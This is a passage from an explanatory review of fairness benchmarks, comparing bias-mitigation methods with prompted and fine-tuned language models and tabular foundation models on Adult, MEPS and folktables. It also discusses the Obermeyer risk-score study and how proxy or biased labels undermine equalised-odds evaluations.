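Li and colleagues compared eight established bias-mitigation methods, including adversarial training and reject-option classification, with eight ways of choosing or relabelling the examples in a prompt. The established methods used the same classifiers as the study's baselines. Each prompt gave GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, 16 examples. Results are averaged over three random splits, except those for fine-tuning, which come from one.

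| Adult | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap, sex | True positive gap, sex | Parity gap, race | True positive gap, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifiers | 0.849 | 0.768 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Established methods, average | 0.834 | 0.752 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompting methods, average | 0.785 | 0.716 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
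| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.871 | 0.794 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The accuracy columns come from the comparison by sex. The established methods were more accurate than the prompting methods and had smaller parity gaps, though their true positive gaps were nearly the same. Without examples, GPT-4o-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy as the ordinary classifiers but much lower plain accuracy, because it flagged more people. An ordinary classifier with a lower threshold would also have a wider parity gap, so prejudice learned from text doesn't explain all of GPT-4o-mini's parity gap of 0.26.

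Some prompts produced small gaps but much lower accuracy. One method groups the training data into clusters and uses an evolutionary search to find a good set of examples. Its balanced version reduced the true positive gap by sex to 0.028, but balanced accuracy fell to 0.663.

More capable models did not reverse the result. The researchers repeated the Adult tests with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Without examples, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.833, but its true positive rate differed by 0.316 between the sexes, a wider gap than GPT-4o-mini's. Averaged over all four models and all eight prompting methods, accuracy was 0.766 and the gap was 0.144. That average includes label flipping, which cut GPT-5's accuracy to 0.536 in the comparison by race. With its best set of examples, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.827 and a gap of 0.074, close to the established methods.

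The strongest evidence for language models comes from fine-tuning. After Li and colleagues applied FairMask, an established method that adjusts the recorded sex, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 0.867 and a true positive gap of only 0.016. But they repeated the evaluation on the same test set, so the results do not show how much the gap varies between splits. The accuracy is no better than the 0.87 that Bordt and colleagues got from boosted trees, which Li and colleagues did not test. Fine-tuning cost an average of $8.32 and took 1.1 hours per task and method.

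#### Why earlier tests looked better

Several earlier studies tested language models on samples with equal numbers of people in every combination of group and label. Li and colleagues drew 512 people from Adult in this way and another 512 at random. The average parity gap by sex was 0.074 in the balanced sample and 0.162 in the random one. A smaller gap is expected in the balanced sample because balancing removes the difference in base rates.

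Balancing should not systematically change gaps in true positive rates, and the gaps by sex were almost the same in the two samples (0.093 and 0.089). The gap by race was 0.090 in the balanced sample and 0.172 in the random one. Chance is a likely reason for this difference, since a random sample of 512 contains only about 11 high-earning non-white people. Balanced samples give misleading estimates of demographic parity in a real population, but they can give more precise estimates of error rates.

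### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. A researcher gives it a table of labelled people (the context) and the rows to be predicted. The model compares them and returns all the predictions at once, with no training on the new task. It reads the table's values directly, whereas a language model needs them written as text.

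In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) tested three pretrained tabular models on ACSIncome and other tasks, though not on Adult or MEPS. The models do not accept weights for individual records, so reweighing cannot be applied directly. The researchers instead chose which people's records to put in the context. The most reliable method kept only people whose protected attribute a separate classifier could not confidently predict. This narrowed the gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy, while balancing the number of people from each group was less effective.

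The 2026 paper *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* builds fairness into the original training. Its model, FairTFM, learns from 300,000 artificial tables, each with 150 rows and six features. For each table, the procedure is:

1. Pick a feature at random, treat it as the protected attribute and remove it from the inputs.
2. Split the rows into a labelled context and a set to be predicted.
3. Train one part of the network to predict the label and another to predict the protected attribute.
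4. Reverse the training signal from the second part before it reaches the shared layers, so that they learn to hide the attribute.

This is adversarial training, except that the attribute changes from table to table. A user can therefore mark sex as the protected attribute in the context, and the model does not need new people's sex as an input. The setting λ controls how strongly training hides the attribute.

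Adult supplies three of the paper's 12 test tasks from outside the American Community Survey, one each for sex, race and age, but the paper reports only averages:

| Average over 12 tasks | Accuracy | Parity gap | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, an ordinary tabular foundation model | 0.793 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.780 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| XGBoost with the reductions approach, for parity | 0.777 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
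| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.752 | 0.049 | 0.056 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.708 | 0.011 | 0.015 |

FairTFM has the smallest gaps but also the lowest accuracy. With λ = 0.7, it ranks people as well as XGBoost does, so a better decision threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy. The paper does not compare FairTFM with TabPFNv2.5 using a separate threshold for each group, which would be a demanding test given Cruz and Hardt's results.

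### No equivalent tests on MEPS

No published study appears to test the fairness of a language model on the MEPS utilisation task, and neither study of tabular foundation models uses MEPS. Researchers who have used the dataset recently, such as Rahman and colleagues, train ordinary neural networks.

To test a language model, researchers would first need to translate variable names such as "DFHEAR42" and codes such as −1 into words, and their wording could affect the predictions. A tabular foundation model could use the numbers as they are. Panel 19 has 15,830 people, which exceeds TabPFNv2's limit of 10,000 rows but not TabICL's limit of 500,000. Both models were in the 2025 study. The survey weights would be a harder problem because these tabular models do not accept them.

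## Judging what a result says about real income and healthcare decisions

The hypothetical care programme in the MEPS task is meant to help people who are ill, but the MEPS label counts visits and nights in hospital. Healthcare use is a proxy label, a recorded outcome used in place of the quantity that matters, which here is illness. A mitigation method can close every measured gap in use and still leave one group with less help than its illnesses warrant. The best evidence of this comes from a commercial system whose patient records covered both health and care.

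### A risk score that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a risk score that US health systems and insurers use to choose patients for care management, which offers extra nursing attention and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year.

The researchers obtained scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients of a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th for it. The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The researchers compared each score with the patient's costs and health over the following year.

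The developer trained the score to predict total medical cost, and its cost predictions were well calibrated. At the median score, Black patients later had medical costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and blood test results than white patients with the same score.

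Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot be the reason for the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several others, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

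### What changed with the target

The study's best-known result comes from a simulation that replaced white patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it who had more chronic conditions, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used health records from the year being predicted, which no real model would have in advance.

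A second experiment is closer to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data, again without race, varying only the target. The table describes the top 3% of patients in the remaining third.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
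| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, without any fairness method. But that group accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters to an insurer that runs the programme to save money.

Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new prediction target that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758.

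The hospital's averages suggest that counting visits instead of dollars would still understate Black patients' needs relative to white patients'. White patients averaged 5.6 outpatient visits, emergency visits and hospital days a year, added together roughly as in the MEPS label, and Black patients averaged 5.4. That count would have made the two groups look about equally needy, even though Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and white patients 1.2. The link between illness and use is probably weaker in MEPS, because it also includes uninsured people.

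### Why equalised odds can keep the bias in a label

Equalised odds compares predictions with recorded labels, so errors in the labels affect the result. In the earlier example, a quarter of each group needs a lot of care, but half of the non-white people in need never reach ten visits. The table shows two invented models, each tested on 1,000 white and 1,000 non-white people. The models differ only in their predictions for the 125 non-white people who needed a lot of care but had fewer than ten visits.

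| | White, both models | Non-white, model A | Non-white, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need a lot of care | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Recorded as high users | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| Recorded high users flagged | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| In need but not recorded, flagged | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Not in need, flagged | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Measured true positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Measured false positive rate | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
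| Share of people in need who get help | 80% | 44% | 80% |

Model A satisfies equalised odds exactly, but it helps barely half as large a share of non-white people in need as of white people in need. Model B helps both groups equally but fails the test, because 100 ill people have negative labels and so count as false positives. Enforcing equalised odds on model B would require taking help away from some non-white people or giving it to white people who don't need it.

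Because equal opportunity ignores false positives, it does better with model B. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves a general version of this for data in which favourable labels in one group go missing at random. Under certain conditions, training with an equal opportunity constraint recovers the best classifier, which equalised odds rules out. Giving the remaining favourable labels more weight also recovers it.

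The condition "at random" matters because Model A also passes the equal opportunity test. Model A resembles what could happen if people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses, so that their records make them look healthy. That is quite likely in MEPS, where many of the features are diagnoses.

Experiments that deliberately corrupt labels support the same conclusion. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of a disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable ones, which harmed equal opportunity considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) ran simulations in which 40% of the majority's labels were wrong. The further the minority's rate of wrong labels was from 40%, the less well training with equalised odds recovered the ideal classifier for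 the minority.

Such experiments work because the researchers know the original labels. Nobody has a corrected set of labels for MEPS. Some method papers, such as *FairBalance* (2021), openly assume that their labels are correct and fair. A classifier can satisfy either calibration or equalised odds and still preserve an existing bias, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues point out in a 2018 article excerpted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

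### Spending and health in MEPS

Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy looked for the hospital's pattern in MEPS, using their forecast of who would be in the top tenth for spending the following year. In panel 20, 7.1% of Black people and 10.7% of white people were in that tenth. The researchers ranked everyone by the model's score and selected the top 10%, first with an ordinary logistic regression and then with one trained on reweighed data.

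| | Ordinary, white | Ordinary, Black | Reweighed, white | Reweighed, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected | 10.7% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 11% |
| Chronic conditions | 4.89 | 5.18 | 4.96 | 4.84 |
| Self-rated physical health (5 is poor) | 3.55 | 3.90 | 3.58 | 3.62 |
| Self-rated mental health (5 is poor) | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.57 | 2.76 |
| Nights in hospital the next year | 1.32 | 2.58 | 1.41 | 2.33 |

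Under the ordinary model, Black people had to be in worse health than white people to be selected. Reweighing raised the Black selection rate from 0.64 to 1.11 times the white rate and narrowed the health gap between the two selected groups. Balanced accuracy fell from just under 73% to a little over 71%.

This test is more useful than most on MEPS because it covers the health of the people selected as well as the selection rates. But reweighing uses no information about health beyond what the model already had, so the close match in self-rated physical health is partly luck. The gap in hospital nights remained large. The averages for Black people come from only about a tenth of one panel's Black respondents, and the paper gives no margins of error.

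The paper's own tables only partly support its broader claim that Black people in the survey are sicker than white people on almost all measures. In panel 20, Black people rated their health slightly worse (2.23 against 2.08) and spent more nights in hospital (0.45 against 0.33), but they reported fewer chronic conditions (1.8 against 1.97). In panel 19, they again reported fewer conditions and had slightly fewer emergency visits and hospital nights.

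Fewer reported conditions could mean less illness, fewer diagnoses or a younger population, and the tables don't adjust for age. The hospital study had blood tests to help settle such questions, whereas MEPS relies on interviews. Although the MEPS results match the hospital study's for the people selected for help, they are therefore much weaker evidence about the overall health of the two groups.

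### Adult without a decision

Adult's label raises a different issue because it can be accurate and still reflect discrimination. If an employer underpays a woman, the label correctly records her low income, and a model that correctly predicts that income will score well on every measure computed from the label.

The usual objection to Adult is that no real decision depends on the prediction and that the data come from people surveyed in 1994. Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism towards broad real-world claims based on Adult or the other two most popular fairness datasets.

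Ding and colleagues describe uses for their census datasets that don't require the label to record a real decision. Social scientists use such data to study inequality, while fairness researchers can use them to compare methods, see how fairness measures conflict, and test whether a method still works in a new setting. Fabris and colleagues grant the old datasets some merits for this purpose. The records come from real human processes and include protected attributes, base rates differ between groups, and nobody made up the data to suit a particular method.

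The reply is convincing for narrow claims. If a method is meant to equalise selection rates and fails to do so on Adult, that is evidence against the method, whatever the label means. Success on Adult is weaker evidence that the method works, especially since the accuracy lost by enforcing parity changes with the income cut-off.

A result on Adult also doesn't tell practitioners what they usually want to know, which is whether the fairness gained is worth the accuracy lost. Losing two points of accuracy on Adult affects nobody, so a paper has no basis for calling that loss "acceptable". In a care programme, the same loss would mean that nurses spend time on people who don't need it or that ill people get no call, and these errors are not equally bad.

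### New people, new states and later years

A claim about methods still has to hold beyond the rows that produced it. On MEPS, the toolkit's other panels provide one such test. The reweighed logistic regression gives these results:

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | Parity ratio | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 19 | Panel 19 test set | 0.754 | 0.752 | −0.004 | −0.015 |
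| Panel 19 | Panel 20 | 0.731 | 0.806 | +0.030 | +0.007 |
| Panel 19 | Panel 21 | 0.738 | 0.744 | −0.004 | −0.014 |
| Panel 20 | Panel 21 | 0.737 | 0.830 | +0.002 | −0.002 |

The error gaps stay small on new people, which is encouraging. Balanced accuracy drops by about 0.02, roughly the margin of error of the first test. With the same model and threshold, the parity ratio passes the four-fifths test on panel 20 but fails it on panel 21. This is because the two groups' base rates are closer together in panel 20, and when a model's error rates are nearly equal across groups, each group's rate of positive predictions follows its base rate.

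Retraining on panel 20 seems to fix the problem, raising the ratio on panel 21 to 0.830, but some of the improvement may come from flagging more people. The retrained model uses a threshold of 0.19 instead of 0.22 and flags about 38% of white and 32% of non-white people in panel 21, compared with 32% and 24% for the older model. This is also an easy test, because the panels use the same questionnaire and are at most a year apart.

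#### From state to state

Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on ACSIncome data from one state and tested them on the other 49. Accuracy and the parity gap between white and Black people both varied substantially, and each could rise or fall. Adjusting the thresholds to give parity in the training state didn't guarantee parity elsewhere.

A method's effect also varied by state, even when the training and test data came from the same state. The learned fair representations method cut the parity gap by 10 percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others. A lender that validated a method in California would therefore have to validate it again before using it in Indiana.

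#### From year to year

Results over time look steadier. A model trained on national data from 2014 lost a little accuracy on each later year up to 2018, while its parity gap hardly changed, with or without mitigation. Ding and colleagues found this somewhat surprising.

The parity result may simply reflect that the measure ignores the true labels. If people's ages, jobs and schooling change little in four years, an unchanged model will flag nearly the same shares of each group, however much incomes rise. Accuracy does depend on the labels, which change as inflation lifts more people over a fixed $50,000 line each year. The researchers refer to similar results for other fairness measures, which this explanation would not cover. Four years is also short compared with the age of the Adult dataset.

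For a longer view, Ding and colleagues trained one model on their reconstruction of Adult and another on ACSIncome data from 2018:

| | 1994 data | 2018 data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, white | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The comparison uses two separate models, so it doesn't show how a model trained on 1994 data would perform on people in 2018. It also doesn't establish that the gap grew. If the researchers tested on about 30% of the 1994 data, the test set included only about 170 Black high earners, and the true positive rate for Black people alone has a margin of error of about ±7.5 points. The surveys and their definitions of income also differ, and $50,000 bought much less in 2018.

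It is safer to conclude, as Ding and colleagues do, that more data and the passage of time did not remove the gap. They contrast this with face recognition, where IBM reported that errors for darker-skinned women fell tenfold after it retrained a system on more diverse photographs. Retraining could help there because a clear photograph contains the information the system needs. Ten facts about a worker do not determine her income, so a model will keep making errors, and those errors will keep falling unequally across groups because the groups' base rates differ.

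### ACSIncome and the other replacements

ACSIncome is one of five tasks in folktables, a Python package that Ding and colleagues released in 2021. The package draws on the American Community Survey, which about 3.5 million US households a year are legally required to answer. The figures below are for 2018.

| Task | Question | People | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Accuracy of boosted trees |
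|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Is income above $50,000? | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Does a low-income person under 65 have public health insurance? | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Did a person aged 18 to 35 have the same address a year ago? | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Does the person have a job? | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Is the commute longer than 20 minutes? | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

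ACSIncome applies nearly the same filters as Adult but has only ten features. At its release, the package covered the 50 states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, or 255 datasets per task. Researchers can therefore study small racial groups and repeat a test in many places. ACSMobility is a less useful task because the trees are only about two percentage points more accurate than always predicting the same answer, which leaves little accuracy for a fairness method to lose.

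*FedCF* (2025) calls the newer folktables data widely used in fairness work, but researchers have mostly used it alongside Adult. *FCx* (2026) describes folktables as a comparable replacement for Adult and then uses both. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) also tests on both. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) gathers more than 40 datasets, including Adult and ten versions of the folktables tasks. Its copy of Adult has 32,560 rows, one fewer than the training file, perhaps because a program read the first person's row as column headings.

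Researchers also still use the old MEPS panels. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) uses Adult and the 2015 and 2016 MEPS data from IBM's toolkit, and describes its datasets as needing no further cleaning. However, the MEPS data include children with a physical health score of −1, which suggests that the data need more cleaning.

The greater choice again makes results hard to compare, and the numbers in these three papers are not comparable even though all of them use ACSIncome. Angelozzi and Arcolezi set the income cut-off at $38,000, the median in their data. Naidu keeps the cut-off at $50,000, samples 50,000 people from California, Texas and New York, and reduces race to white and non-white. *FedCF* divides income into four brackets and keeps nine racial categories. A researcher with 255 datasets and a free choice of cut-off also has many chances to find a combination on which a method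 does well.

Newer census data solve the problem of outdated data and much of the problem of small sample size. But they still cover only the United States, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, and predicting a stranger's income does not correspond to a real decision, whether the data come from 1994 or 2018.

None of the five tasks replaces MEPS. The closest, ACSPublicCoverage, predicts who has public insurance, which does not reliably indicate who is ill. A better health benchmark would need a measure of illness that doesn't depend on how often people see a doctor, such as blood tests taken from everyone in the sample.
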